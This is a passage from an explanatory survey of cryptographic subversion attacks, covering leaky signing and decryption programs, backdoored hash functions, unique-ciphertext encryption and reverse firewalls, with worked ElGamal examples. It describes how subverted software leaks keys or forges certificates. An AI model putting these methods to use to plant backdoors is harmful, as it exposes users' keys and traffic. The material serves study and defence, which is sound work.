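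A defence for randomised algorithms needs more than black-box tests. Bemmann, Chen and Jager, in *Subversion-Resilient Public Key Encryption with Practical Watchdogs*, write that security against arbitrary subversion "seems to inherently require" trusted components, assumptions about how the system is built, or both. They also list what the main proposals assume. One puts an honest device between the user and the network, and another relies on an initial period in which the software was still honest. A defence for random number generators passes their output through a further function that is at least partly hidden from the attacker. Designers can also split an algorithm into parts that a tester checks separately, but then they must trust the code that joins the parts. None of these assumptions is clearly weaker than the others, so the choice depends on what a system's users have good reason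 to trust.

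## Attacks on signatures, receivers, protocols and hash functions

Besides encryption software, an attacker can replace the program that signs a message, the program that decrypts or checks it on arrival, or a function that has no secret to leak.

### Stealing a signing key

Anyone who steals a signing key can sign anything in the owner's name. The theft matters most when the owner is a *certificate authority*, an organisation that signs certificates stating which public key belongs to which website. A thief with the authority's key can impersonate any site to browsers that trust the authority, and can then read the traffic however strong the encryption is. *Subversion-Resilient Signatures* (Ateniese, Magri and Venturi, 2015) therefore argues that subverted signatures are more dangerous in practice than subverted encryption.

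In one model of attacks on signatures, the attacker replaces the signing algorithm but leaves key generation and verification alone. The attacker can see the user's public key before choosing a subversion, and can switch to a different subversion at any time. The model covers malware that keeps changing the software on an infected machine. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message they never asked the subverted signing program to sign.

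The biased-ciphertext attack also works on signatures, where each signature's secret label leaks one bit of the signing key. But it needs about seven random bits per signature, and some schemes use fewer. A scheme by Katz and Wang uses only one, so the subverted program can choose between only two signatures. Both have the wrong label a quarter of the time, so the attacker would recover a 256-bit key without error with probability (3/4)^256, or about 10^−32.

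Ateniese and colleagues therefore devised a second attack, which works even with one random bit. The attacker must be able to compute the random bits from the finished signature, which is possible for the Katz-Wang scheme and many others in use. The random bits can then carry the leak directly, as the initial vector does in the attacks on encryption.

Removing the randomness helps only partly. Some schemes, such as the standardised EdDSA, compute the normally random value from the key and the message, so an honest program always signs a given message in the same way. But a verifier usually cannot tell whether the program computed that value as specified, because only someone with the signing key can recompute the correct signature and compare. Ateniese and colleagues call a subversion *publicly undetectable* if testers with only the public key cannot notice it, and *secretly undetectable*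 if even the key's owner cannot. They proved that some subversions are publicly but not secretly undetectable, so only the key's owner can detect them.

A *unique* signature scheme gives stronger protection because verification accepts only one signature for each message. Ateniese and colleagues proved that such schemes resist every subversion whose signatures always verify. Some, including a version of RSA, are fast and well established. The researchers judged the signature schemes then used for certificates, TLS and SSH to be vulnerable, and suggested that people should perhaps stop using them. In *Subversion-Resilient Signatures without Random Oracles*, Bemmann, Berndt and Chen (2023) later proved that another classical signature scheme resists subversion if a trusted tester checks its components.

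### Receivers that leak through rejections

*Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, by Armour and Poettering, shows how a receiver's subverted decryption algorithm can leak the user's key to an attacker who does not see the decrypted messages. Most modern software uses *authenticated encryption*, which lets the receiver check that nobody has altered a ciphertext. The decryption algorithm either returns the message or rejects the ciphertext, and an eavesdropper can often tell which, for example because the sender retransmits a dropped packet. The subverted algorithm leaks the key through these rejections.

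In their passive attack, the subverted program rejects a few valid ciphertexts. As in the memoryless attacks on encryption, a secret function assigns each ciphertext a position in the key and a bit. If the key has that bit at that position, the program occasionally rejects the ciphertext; otherwise it decrypts normally. Each wrongful rejection gives the attacker one bit of the key. Recovering a 128-bit key again takes about 695 wrongful rejections on average, so a program that wrongly rejects one ciphertext in a thousand leaks the key over about 695,000 ciphertexts.

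In Armour and Poettering's active attack, the program decrypts every valid ciphertext but also accepts a few forged ones. The attacker sends altered ciphertexts and learns about the key by observing which ones the program accepts. Degabriele and colleagues had earlier proposed an encryption program that leaks when the user encrypts a particular trigger input. Armour and Poettering doubted that attackers could often arrange this, because applications dictate the format of messages and nonces usually come from a counter. An attacker can much more easily send the receiver an altered ciphertext.

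These attacks contradicted earlier work, which had suggested that authenticated encryption resists subversion if it is deterministic and has only one valid ciphertext for each set of inputs. Widely used schemes such as GCM, CCM and OCB meet these conditions if the sender and receiver keep their nonces synchronized. Armour and Poettering explained that the earlier work tacitly assumed the receiver's software would still reject forgeries. An attacker who wants to read the messages may be willing to break that guarantee too.

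They described their attacks as undetectable in all previous models, but those models let testers examine only the encryption algorithm. A tester who also examines decryption has a good chance of catching the passive attack. If the program wrongly rejects one ciphertext in a thousand, a tester who decrypts a thousand valid ones has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, whereas an honest program would never fail. The attacker can lower the failure rate, but that slows the leak in proportion. Ordinary users are less likely to notice, since they may blame the network. To catch the active attack, testers must also submit forged ciphertexts and check that the program rejects them.

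Armour and Poettering extended this approach to message authentication, in which the sender uses a shared secret key to compute a short *tag* for each message, and the receiver recomputes the tag to check that the message is genuine. In practice the tags are deterministic, so the sender's program has no random choices to exploit, but a subverted receiver can still leak the key by accepting or rejecting messages. The attacker can then forge a tag for any message. If a device uses the same key to check software updates, the attacker can send it an update that contains subverted encryption software.

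Armour and Poettering also warned about trusted platform modules, security chips found in most laptops and desktops. Many known ways of exploiting a tampered chip require the attacker to be near it, but these attacks work remotely because other software can see whether the chip accepts a message. In 2022 they extended their method to any scheme in which the receiver holds a secret key, including public-key encryption. Defenders therefore have to check the software at both ends of a conversation.

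### Protocols that need fresh randomness

Protocols such as TLS combine encryption and authentication with a procedure for agreeing on new keys. Their designers often aim for two further properties.

*Forward secrecy* means that someone who steals a long-term key cannot use it to decrypt earlier sessions. Protocols provide it by generating a new random secret for each session, as the encyclopedia entry *Forward secrecy* explains. *Post-compromise security* protects later messages. In a doctoral thesis, Robert describes it as limiting a breach at one end of the channel to a certain number of messages, after which the channel "heals". Healing also requires new secrets that the attacker does not know.

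*ASAP* (Berndt, Wichelmann and colleagues, 2020) argued that forward secrecy implies that substitution attacks are possible, and the published version (2022) extends the claim to post-compromise security. To provide either property, a program has to keep choosing random values, and a subverted program can leak secrets through those choices. The two properties also offer little protection against such a program, because they limit the damage from a one-time key theft, while a subverted program also chooses the next key.

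Berndt and colleagues analysed TLS, the virtual private network protocol WireGuard, and Signal, a protocol for encrypted messaging. In TLS and WireGuard, a subverted program could leak long-term secrets within a few messages, and the attacker could then impersonate the victim. They judged that users would be unlikely to notice. Signal was more resistant, because the attacker needed many more messages. But in the 2020 version they added that an attacker who obtained a user's long-term Signal key could break Signal's security completely, because of how it supported several devices per user.

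A protocol designer can slow such a leak by leaving the program fewer free choices, but cannot remove fresh secrets without losing the properties that depend on them. Niot (2025), in *Subversion-resilient key-exchange in the post-quantum world*, set a more modest goal for an outside device that filters a protocol's messages. The device only has to restore a particular security property that the protocol lost through subversion, not stop every leak.

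### Functions that hold no secret

A *hash function* turns an input of any length into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. It should be infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash. In their 2025 work on public algorithms, Bellare and colleagues showed how an attacker can replace a hash function with one that has a back door. The attacker can then construct an input that produces any given hash, while choosing most of the input's contents.

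A simple back door could return whatever value follows a secret password at the start of an input. But anyone who intercepts such an input learns the password and can use the back door too. Bellare and colleagues prevented this with a digital signature. The subverted function contains the attacker's public key and returns a chosen output only if the input includes a request signed with the matching secret key. For all other inputs, it returns the honest result. This gives the back door exclusivity, because nobody else can sign a new request.

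A tester can notice the back door only by submitting a request with the attacker's valid signature. Bellare and colleagues proved that a tester's advantage is at most twice the chance of forging such a signature.

The same construction works on signature verification. The attacker can then forge a signature that the subverted software accepts for any message and public key. This works even if the signature scheme is deterministic or unique, because the attacker never needs the signer's key. A unique scheme protects the signer's key from subverted signing software, but does not protect people whose verification software is subverted. Some blockchains rely on short proofs that software can check without interacting with whoever wrote them, and a subverted checker could accept a proof of any false statement.

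Bellare and colleagues also described an attack on passwords. A server often stores the hash of each user's password combined with a random value called a *salt*. When someone logs in, the server hashes the password they enter with the same salt and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who knows the stored hash and salt could use the back door to construct a different password that the server would accept.

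### Forged certificates

A browser checks a website's certificate by hashing its contents and verifying the certificate authority's signature on the hash. Bellare and colleagues showed that an attacker can forge certificates by replacing either step.

An attacker who replaces signature verification can forge a certificate from any authority, with any contents and a signature that the subverted browser accepts. Replacing the hash function takes more work. The attacker starts with a genuine certificate, forges another from the same authority, and uses the back door to give both the same hash. The authority's signature on the genuine certificate is then also valid for the forged one. The forged certificate must contain two extra fields, one for the hash and one for the attacker's own signature, but the attacker can choose almost everything else in it.

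Researchers had forged certificates before by exploiting a weak hash function. In 2007 Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger presented two certificates with the same hash under the older function MD5. They had to create both together, which they estimated took two months. An attacker with a back door could forge a certificate at any time with almost no effort.

The forgery works only on devices that run the subverted code. A browser with unsubverted software would compute a different hash or find the signature invalid, and would reject the certificate. Testing before use will almost certainly not reveal the back door, but defenders who keep the certificates they receive could recheck them with independent software. They might also notice that the subverted code takes longer to run. Bellare and colleagues expected the delay to be small compared with the rest of certificate validation, but signature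 verification itself would take roughly twice as long, which a tester could measure.

In March 2024 a developer found that someone had planted a similar back door in xz, a compression library that many Linux systems use. According to Bellare and colleagues, the attacker could place a signature and data of their choice in a certificate to change how the software behaved while validating it.

### Substitution combined with key theft

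Malware can also copy a key from the computer and send it out, without changing the encryption algorithm. Bellare, Kane and Rogaway (2016), in *Big-Key Symmetric Encryption*, proposed making the key so large that malware could send out only part of it. The program encrypts with a much shorter key made from bits at random locations in the large one. An attacker with only part of the large key is unlikely to be able to predict the short one. The main drawback is the extra storage, since encryption slows down little.

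This defence is hard to combine with defences against substitution attacks. If the program chooses the random locations, a subverted version can choose them to suit the attacker. Removing all random choice would prevent that, but would also make it easier for a thief to predict which parts of the key to steal.

Colombo and Vizár proved that no symmetric encryption scheme can by itself withstand an attacker who coordinates substitution with key theft, and supported this with an attack they consider realistic. They proposed a new kind of scheme that takes its randomness from an external source instead of the user's program. They gave a construction and proved that it resists both threats at once when the source is verifiable. Users of such a scheme have to rely on something outside their own computer, and the proof does not cover an attacker who can control the source or defeat the checks on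 it.

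## Encryption with only one valid ciphertext

A subverted encryption program hides its leak by choosing among ciphertexts that the receiver would accept. Bellare and colleagues proposed removing this choice with schemes in which the receiver accepts only one ciphertext for each message. The program must then either send that ciphertext, exactly as an honest program would, or cause a decryption failure.

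### Why determinism is not enough

Even when encryption is deterministic, the receiver may accept ciphertexts that an honest sender would never produce. Bellare and Hoang (2015), in *Resisting Randomness Subversion*, illustrate this by taking any deterministic scheme and starting each ciphertext with an extra bit that the decryption algorithm ignores. An honest program always sets this bit to 0. In a symmetric scheme, a subverted program could use it to send one bit of the user's key with each message, disguised with the subversion key. A 128-bit key would leak in 128 messages, all of which would decrypt correctly. A tester who compared the ciphertexts with the specification would soon notice, but a receiver who only decrypted them would not.

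Bellare and colleagues therefore put the condition on decryption. A scheme has *unique ciphertexts* if, for every key, message, accompanying public data and state of the receiver, at most one ciphertext decrypts to that message. Every such scheme is deterministic, because an honest sender's ciphertext must decrypt to the message and only one does. But a deterministic scheme may not have unique ciphertexts, since decryption may ignore a bit of the ciphertext. Deterministic and unique signatures differ in the same way.

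### The zero-advantage theorem

Bellare and colleagues proved that if a scheme has unique ciphertexts and a subversion of it satisfies decryptability, the attacker's advantage in the surveillance game is exactly 0. Only the ciphertext an honest program would send decrypts to the user's message, so the subverted program must send it too. The attacker therefore sees the same ciphertexts from either program and cannot tell the two apart, even with the subversion key.

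This proof holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power because, unlike most security proofs, it has no small term for the chance that someone breaks the underlying cipher. It depends only on how many ciphertexts the receiver would accept, not on the secrecy of the user's key, which the subverted program has anyway.

The theorem does not show that a scheme keeps messages private, since a scheme that sends every message unencrypted also has unique ciphertexts. Designers have to prove privacy separately. That proof then also covers any subverted program that satisfies decryptability, because such a program produces the same output as an honest one.

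### Counters in place of randomness

Bellare and colleagues gave two constructions. The first extends an older method called *encode-then-encipher*. It uses a keyed permutation, which works like a block cipher but scrambles a whole message of any length at once. The user's key has two halves, and the sender and receiver each keep a counter. To encrypt a message, the sender

1. writes the current counter value in front of the message;
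2. scrambles the result with the permutation under the first half of the key, which gives a string W;
3. computes a tag T from W and the public data under the second half of the key;
4. sends W and T, and adds one to the counter.

The receiver recomputes the tag, unscrambles W, and accepts the message only if the tag is correct and the counter value inside W matches the receiver's own. For a given counter value and message, the permutation produces only one W, and W and the public data produce only one tag, so the receiver rejects every other pair. This holds even if the permutation and the tag function are insecure, but they need to be secure to hide the message and prevent forgeries. When the counter runs out of values, the program refuses to encrypt. A 32-bit counter would allow about 4.3 billion messages.

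The likely candidates for the permutation process each message twice, which could make the scheme slower than those in common use. In the full version of their paper, Bellare and colleagues gave a more practical construction, based on schemes that take a nonce as input and are otherwise deterministic. The nonce must never repeat under the same key but does not have to be random, so a counter can supply it.

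This second construction requires the scheme to be *tidy*. In a tidy scheme, if a ciphertext decrypts to a message under some nonce, encrypting that message with that nonce gives the same ciphertext. Two different ciphertexts therefore cannot decrypt to the same message under the same nonce, since both would have to equal its encryption. Most practical nonce-based schemes are tidy, including CCM, GCM and OCB, and they stay about as fast when a counter supplies the nonce.

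The sender needs the counter so that repeated messages don't produce identical ciphertexts, and the receiver needs one to check that each ciphertext uses the expected value. If the sender instead transmitted the counter value with each ciphertext and the receiver accepted any value, each message would have as many valid ciphertexts as the counter has values, and a subverted program could leak the key by choosing among them. A receiver that stores nothing must either accept several ciphertexts for the same message or let eavesdroppers see when messages repeat.

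Keeping the two counters synchronized is easy on a reliable connection that delivers every message in order. It is harder when messages are lost, because a receiver that tolerates gaps gives the sender's program some choice again. A computer restored from an old backup may also reuse counter values, and many nonce-based schemes lose their privacy guarantee when a nonce repeats. However, the program needs no random bits once it has a key.

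### A trigger that testers cannot guess

The theorem assumes that subverted ciphertexts never fail to decrypt. Degabriele and colleagues showed that if the attacker accepts a tiny risk of decryption failure, no symmetric scheme that can encrypt messages of reasonable length is secure under the 2014 definition.

Their subverted program contains a random 128-bit string, which serves as the subversion key. It encrypts every message honestly, but if the message equals that string, it also appends the user's key to the ciphertext. In the surveillance game, the attacker submits the string as a message, takes the key from the end of the ciphertext and checks that the key decrypts the rest. The attacker's advantage is close to 1. The attack works whether or not the scheme uses randomness or keeps state, because the leak does not depend on a choice among valid ciphertexts.

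Random testing misses this input trigger because the program behaves perfectly on every other message. A test that finds nothing rules out only the messages it tried, and gives no clue about where to look next. After q messages, a tester's advantage is at most

q/2^128.

Someone who tested a billion different messages a second for a century would have less than one chance in 10^20 of finding the trigger. A faster computer helps only by trying more messages, since there is no cipher to break.

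The trigger could also be an IP address, a username or a location instead of a message, and Degabriele and colleagues saw no reason to assume that attackers cannot influence such details. But a tester could find some of these triggers much more easily. For example, the older version of the internet protocol has only about 4.3 billion addresses.

Receivers might not notice the attack, even though the altered ciphertext should fail to decrypt. An attacker who intercepts the ciphertext can copy the attached key, remove it and forward the rest, which decrypts normally. If one vendor supplies the software at both ends, the attacker may also have replaced the decryption algorithm. Even if the user sees a failure, it may look like an ordinary fault.

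Degabriele and colleagues also objected that the 2014 definition is too weak. It excludes any subversion that could cause a decryption failure, however unlikely. A scheme can therefore count as secure even if its users have only a one in 2^128 chance of catching the attacker.

### Checking every message

Since nobody can find a good trigger in advance, Degabriele and colleagues proposed looking for the leak itself. Their definition drops decryptability and uses a different detection game. The attacker first plays the surveillance game against a single user, while the referee records every message, its public data and the resulting ciphertext. A detector receives this record and the user's key, and guesses whether the program was subverted. A scheme is secure if a single detector has an advantage at least as large as the attacker's for every subversion and attacker strategy.

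The detector must see every message along with the ciphertext as it left the sender, before anyone could repair it in transit. It does not need to know how the subversion works or run the suspect program.

Schemes with unique ciphertexts meet this definition too. A detector can decrypt each ciphertext with a trusted copy of the decryption algorithm and compare the result with the recorded message. The comparison fails if a subverted program sends anything other than the honest ciphertext. The detector's advantage is therefore the probability p that the program sends a wrong ciphertext at least once during the session. The attacker's advantage is at most p, because the program's output matches an honest program's until it sends a wrong ciphertext. Schemes that use enough randomness do not meet the definition, because even a detector with the user's key cannot detect the biased-ciphertext attack.

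The definition still allows the attacker to succeed once. A trigger can cause a single ciphertext to leak the whole key, and a detector that examines the record the next day will find the leak too late. To prevent the leak, the detector has to check every ciphertext before it is sent and block any that fail, as an online watchdog would. Checking only a sample could miss the ciphertext that leaks the key. The detector also holds the user's key and reads every message, so users have to trust it as much as an honest encryption program.

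### What unique ciphertexts are worth

The 2014 and 2015 analyses recommend the same schemes but disagree about what those schemes achieve. According to the 2014 analysis, unique ciphertexts stop a subverted program from leaking. In the 2015 analysis, the program can still leak, but someone who checks every message can detect it.

Degabriele and colleagues have the better argument about decryptability. A possible failure once in 2^128 messages gives an attacker no reason to give up a subversion. Armour and Poettering, the latter a co-author of the 2015 paper, add that cryptographers routinely ignore risks of this size when they call an encryption scheme secure.

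The 2014 theorem still rules out the attacks best suited to mass surveillance. Against randomised encryption, an agency can extract keys from ordinary traffic without doing anything to the users. With unique ciphertexts, an honest-looking ciphertext carries no hidden information, so the agency has to get a trigger into each target's program. Armour and Poettering doubted it could often do this. Triggers therefore seem more dangerous to selected targets than to a whole population, although a trigger based on network addresses might reach many people at once.

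### The cost in public-key encryption

Counters do not solve the problem for public-key encryption. Anyone can send encrypted messages to the owner of a public key, and Bellare and Hoang considered it impractical for the owner to keep state synchronised with every sender.

If public-key encryption uses no randomness or state, an eavesdropper can confirm a guess at a message by encrypting it with the public key and comparing the result with the intercepted ciphertext. If the message is a four-digit PIN, this takes at most 10,000 attempts. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali described this danger in their 1984 paper on probabilistic encryption. A deterministic public-key scheme therefore cannot offer *semantic security*, the standard guarantee that a ciphertext reveals nothing useful about the message beyond its length.

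Bellare and Hoang accepted a weaker guarantee, which protects only messages that the attacker cannot predict and that do not depend on the public key. That guarantee is enough for a randomly generated key but not for a PIN or a vote. They also showed how to turn any deterministic public-key scheme into one with unique ciphertexts. The receiver decrypts the ciphertext, re-encrypts the result, and rejects the message unless this gives the same ciphertext. The check defeats the ignored-bit trick because honest re-encryption always sets that bit to 0.

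Public-key operations are slow, so programs normally encrypt a long message under a fresh random symmetric key and use the public key only to encrypt that short key. A deterministic program cannot generate the random key. Bellare and Hoang designed a deterministic scheme in which the number of slow operations stays the same however long the message is. The scheme also protects closely related messages, such as two versions of a file that differ by a small edit.

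The same paper describes *hedged* encryption, which provides semantic security when the random bits are good and relies on the unpredictability of the message when they are not. This protects an honest program that has a bad random number generator, but a subverted program can still choose the random bits to suit the attacker.

Bellare and Hoang acknowledged that with unique ciphertexts "we pay in security to protect against ASAs". Designers who want to keep randomness have to trust something else, such as the watchdog that tests the implementation before use in Bemmann and colleagues' authenticated encryption.

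## Reverse firewalls that clean outgoing messages

Schemes with unique ciphertexts give a subverted program no choice of ciphertext. A reverse firewall allows a choice but adds its own randomness to each message so that the message cannot carry hidden information. It is a device between the user's machine and the network, and it protects users from their own machine rather than protecting the machine from outsiders, as an ordinary firewall does. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, who proposed it in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015), imagined a security contractor running it for the user's employer. Earlier researchers had studied wardens who rewrite messages to destroy subliminal channels, but they assumed that the warden was trustworthy.

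### What a reverse firewall must do

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz defined three properties:

- The firewall *maintains functionality* if a protocol that works without it still works with it.
- It *preserves security* if a user with a subverted machine gets the same guarantees from the protocol as a user with an honest one.
- It *resists exfiltration* if the machine cannot leak information through it.

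They defined exfiltration with a game much like the surveillance game. The attacker writes a subverted program for the user's machine. A referee secretly runs either this program or the honest one, in both cases behind the firewall. The attacker sees the resulting traffic and guesses which program produced it. If the attacker's advantage is negligible, the attacker cannot even tell from the traffic whether the subversion worked. In a stricter version, the attacker also controls the people the user communicates with.

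For encryption, preserving security and resisting exfiltration to an eavesdropper are equivalent. They are not equivalent for a *commitment*, in which the sender fixes a value now and reveals it later. A firewall can keep the value hidden until the sender reveals it, whatever the sender's machine does. But no firewall can stop that machine from leaking a secret to the recipient, because the machine can commit to the secret and then reveal it.

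Preserving security and resisting exfiltration each have a strong form, which covers any subverted program, and a weak form, which covers only subverted programs that still perform their intended function. The weak form excludes programs that make decryption fail, but it covers most known attacks, including backdoored random number generators and the biased-ciphertext attack.

### ElGamal encryption modulo 23

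With ElGamal's public-key encryption scheme, a firewall can clean a ciphertext it cannot read. This example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which works the same way as in real systems, where the numbers are hundreds of digits long. The public base is g = 2. Its powers modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11.

The receiver's secret key is 6, and the public key is 2^6 = 64 ≡ 18 (mod 23). To encrypt a message m, the sender's device picks a coin r and sends the pair (2^r, 18^r × m). Suppose the message is 3 and the device uses coin 5. The firewall picks its own coin, 4, and multiplies the first number by 2^4 and the second by 18^4.

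| | Coin | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The device sends | 5 | 2^5 = 9 | 18^5 × 3 = 9 |
| The firewall multiplies by | 4 | 2^4 = 16 | 18^4 = 4 |
| The firewall forwards | 9 | 9 × 16 = 6 | 9 × 4 = 13 |

The receiver decrypts by raising the first number to the power 6 and dividing the second number by the result. For the forwarded pair (6, 13), 6^6 = 12, and 13 divided by 12 is 3, because 3 × 12 = 36 = 13. The receiver gets the right message without needing to know about the firewall.

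Suppose the attacker programmed the device to use coin 5 every time. Given the device's own pair (9, 9), the attacker could compute 18^5 = 3, divide 9 by 3 and read the message without the secret key. The same calculation on the forwarded pair gives the wrong message, 12, because that pair depends on a coin the attacker does not know.

The firewall picks its coin s at random from 0 to 10, and the forwarded pair has the coin r + s (mod 11). For any r, each total from 0 to 10 comes from exactly one value of s. If r = 5, for example, the total is 9 only when s = 4. Each of the 11 possible encryptions of 3 therefore has probability 1/11, however the device chose r. This defeats the biased-ciphertext attack, because the firewall replaces the device's chosen ciphertext with a random encryption of the same message.

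The firewall also has to check the format of what it receives. For example, 5 is not a power of 2 modulo 23, and multiplying it by a power of 2 never makes it one. A device could therefore leak a bit by choosing whether to send a power of 2. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz had their firewall replace any malformed pair with two random powers of 2, which loses the message but prevents the leak.

A receiver may need a firewall too, because a subverted machine could publish a public key whose secret key the attacker knows. The firewall can disguise the public key in the same way. For example, it can multiply the key 18 by 2^3 and publish the result, 6, for which the secret key would be 6 + 3 = 9. A sender who encrypts 3 under this new key with coin 5 sends (9, 6). The firewall divides the second number by 9^3 = 16 to get (9, 9), which the receiver's machine can decrypt with its original secret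 key. The firewall holds only the difference between the two secret keys, not either key itself.

### Why the firewall needs no secrets

A reverse firewall has access only to public information and the messages that pass through it. The definition also requires the protocol to be secure without the firewall. A malicious firewall in front of an honest machine can therefore do no more than any other network attacker the protocol already protects against.

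Dodis, Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Message Transmission with Reverse Firewalls* (2016), add that this argument holds only if the protocol withstands attackers who alter messages. ElGamal encryption alone does not, because a malicious firewall that receives (9, 9) could double the second number and forward (9, 18), which decrypts to 6 instead of 3.

Users can put several firewalls in a row. If a second firewall adds coin 3 to the forwarded pair (6, 13), it sends (2, 8), which still decrypts to 3. The messages stay clean as long as one firewall in the row is honest. If an earlier one is malicious, it and the machine act together as one subverted machine, whose messages the honest firewall cleans. If a later one is malicious, it receives only clean messages and has no more power than anyone else on the network. A company could therefore use firewalls from several vendors and would need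 only one to be honest, but users have no protection if the machine and every firewall are malicious.

The definitions do not cover leaks through timing, so Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz suggest that a real firewall should forward each reply after a fixed interval.

### Protocols for two parties

Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz built firewalls for *oblivious transfer* to show that firewalls could protect more than encryption. In this protocol, a sender has two messages and a receiver picks one. The receiver should learn nothing about the other, and the sender should not learn which one was picked. The two sides exchange powers of a common base, as in ElGamal encryption, so a firewall can rerandomise what they send.

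The sender's firewall has to clean incoming messages as well. The receiver's request contains random numbers, and a dishonest receiver could agree on a particular request with whoever subverted the sender's machine. When that request arrives, the machine sends back a combination of both messages. An honest receiver would almost never send this input trigger by chance, so the machine appears to work normally. To block the attack, the sender also uses the receiver's type of firewall, which rerandomises each request before it reaches the machine, so the trigger never arrives.

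They used this protocol to build one for *private function evaluation*, in which one party has a secret function and the other has a secret input. The second party learns only the function's value at that input and the layout of the function's circuit. The first party learns nothing. The first party describes the function as a circuit of logic gates and encrypts each gate's table. The second party obtains the keys for their input through oblivious transfer and decrypts one entry per gate.

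The firewall has to rerandomise the keys, the ciphertexts and their order in every table without breaking the links between gates. Gentry, Halevi and Vaikuntanathan had designed an encrypted circuit that others could rerandomise, but it worked only if an honest program had built the circuit. The new design also works for circuits built by subverted programs, and the size of each gate no longer grows with the square of the security level. Even so, Dodis and colleagues later called these protocols very inefficient and mostly of theoretical interest.

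Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz gave a more general result for leaks to eavesdroppers, showing how to convert any protocol into one with a suitable firewall for each party. Each party first announces an ElGamal public key, and the others encrypt all their later messages under it. The firewalls rerandomise both the keys and the ciphertexts. A party that wants to abort sends an encrypted notice and continues to the end of the protocol, because stopping early could reveal information. The conversion adds at most one broadcast message per party.

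Encrypting a machine's outgoing messages does not stop it from leaking to the party who decrypts them. Encryption can also interfere with other firewalls that need to compare or compute with the original messages. A designer may therefore have to choose between a firewall that stops leaks to eavesdroppers and one that preserves the protocol's other guarantees.

### Sending long messages

Public-key encryption such as ElGamal's is slow, so programs normally use it only to send a symmetric key that encrypts the message. Dodis and colleagues showed that a reverse firewall cannot protect this method. A subverted program could always use one symmetric key that the attacker knows. The firewall can rerandomise the encryption of that key, but this does not change the key itself.

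To fix this, the firewall would have to replace the key without knowing it and convert the encrypted message to match the new key. Dodis and colleagues proved that any symmetric scheme that allowed this could be turned into a public-key scheme. Such a scheme would be no faster than public-key encryption, so there would be no reason to use it.

An alternative is *key agreement*, in which both parties contribute to the key. In the Diffie-Hellman protocol, the sender picks a secret a and sends A = g^a, and the receiver picks a secret b and sends B = g^b. Both can compute g^(ab), but an eavesdropper cannot. A firewall can pick a random number α and raise A and B to the power α as they pass. The two parties then agree on g^(abα), and the firewall does not learn this key either.

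This protects the sender, but the receiver's machine replies last. It can compute the key before it replies, so it can try different values of b until the key begins with a 0. To prevent this, Dodis and colleagues had the receiver's machine commit to B before it sees A. Without opening the commitment, the firewall raises the committed value to the power α and rerandomises the commitment. The resulting protocol has three messages and is about as fast as commonly used ones, but it protects only against passive eavesdroppers.

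### When the receiver rejects altered messages

An active attacker can impersonate each party to the other. Key-agreement protocols usually prevent this by having both parties sign a record of all the messages they sent and received. If anyone alters a message, the two records differ and the parties reject the key. But a reverse firewall also alters messages, so it would make the parties reject the key too. Bemmann and colleagues describe this as a general problem, in that firewalls can rerandomise many kinds of cryptography but not the kinds meant to prove that a message is authentic, at least without strong extra assumptions.

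Dodis and colleagues got around it by having the parties sign a value that the firewall changes in the same way for both. They used a *bilinear map*, a function e of two numbers for which

e(A^α, B) = e(A, B^α).

The sender's machine has its own A and the altered B^α, while the receiver's machine has A^α and B. Both machines still compute the same value of e and sign it. The firewall can also compute this value, so it can check the signatures and block messages that fail. The protocol uses unique signatures so that the signatures cannot leak information. It takes four messages and a small, fixed number of public-key operations, and its designers recommended it for practical use. The proof relies on a stronger assumption than the usual one for Diffie-Hellman key agreement.

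They also considered a single-message protocol that uses encryption designed to withstand active attackers and still allow rerandomisation. Such encryption exists, but it is slow for long messages, and existing versions protect only against subverted programs that produce valid ciphertexts. Bemmann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody knew of a suitable scheme without this restriction.

Some leaks remain in the four-message protocol. Once the parties have a key, the sender encrypts with a symmetric scheme that has unique ciphertexts, and the firewall forwards the result unchanged. The subverted program cannot choose among ciphertexts for a given message, but if it can choose the message, it can try different ones until the ciphertext begins with several zeros. It could also refuse to communicate whenever the first bit of the user's bank account number is 0. The firewall could hide such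 a refusal only by forging messages from the user, which it cannot do without the user's signing key.

### Sharing a key with the firewall

In *Designing Reverse Firewalls for the Real World*, Bossuat, Bultel and colleagues (2020) aimed to stop a program from leaking information through its choice of messages. They argued that a firewall cannot do this without the key that encrypts the messages. In their protocol, the client and server therefore agree on two keys, one that only they know and one that the firewall also knows.

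To avoid the bilinear map, the client starts two Diffie-Hellman exchanges at once. It encrypts its secret number for the second exchange under the firewall's public key, so the firewall can compute that exchange's key. The firewall rerandomises both exchanges. The server signs the altered values, and the firewall passes on the numbers the client needs to check the signature.

The client then sends each message in two layers:

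1. It encrypts the message under the first key to get a ciphertext C.
2. It picks a random r, hashes r together with the second key to get a string as long as C, and combines the string with C bit by bit. It adds a tag computed from the same two inputs and the result.
3. The firewall removes the outer layer to recover C. It picks a new random value, adds a new outer layer and tag, and forwards the result.
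4. The server removes both layers.

The subverted client may have picked its message so that C contains a pattern. But the firewall covers C with a string that looks random to anyone who lacks the second key, and it picks the new random value after the client has sent its message. Ordinary encryption would not be enough for the outer layer, because it is proven secure only for messages picked by someone who does not know the key, and the client knows both keys.

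Bossuat and colleagues proved that the protocol resists exfiltration to an attacker between the firewall and the server. They treated the hash functions as perfectly random and assumed the server follows the protocol. The proof does not cover leaks through the number or length of messages, so the client would have to pad messages to hide their length.

This firewall breaks the original rule because it has a private key and shares a secret with the user. The extra trust this requires is limited, because a malicious firewall can remove only the outer layer and cannot read the messages. A larger practical drawback is that both the client and the server must adopt the new protocol.

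All these designs depend on Diffie-Hellman or related problems, which a large quantum computer could solve. In *Subversion-resilient Key-exchange in the Post-quantum World* (2025), Duverger, Fouque and colleagues therefore introduced a form of *key encapsulation* (a public-key method for sending a random key) that a firewall can rerandomise. One version uses Diffie-Hellman and another is based on Kyber, a lattice scheme meant to resist quantum computers. CryptoVerif, a program for checking cryptographic proofs, confirmed the security of the resulting key-exchange protocol.

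### Proofs and computations among many parties

An *interactive proof* can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing why. For example, the owner of the ElGamal public key 18 can prove that they know the secret key 6 using Claus Schnorr's method. The prover picks a random number, say 5, and sends 2^5 = 9. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 2. The prover sends 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 = 6 (mod 11), and the verifier checks that 2^6 and 9 × 18^2 are equal, which they are, since both are 18.

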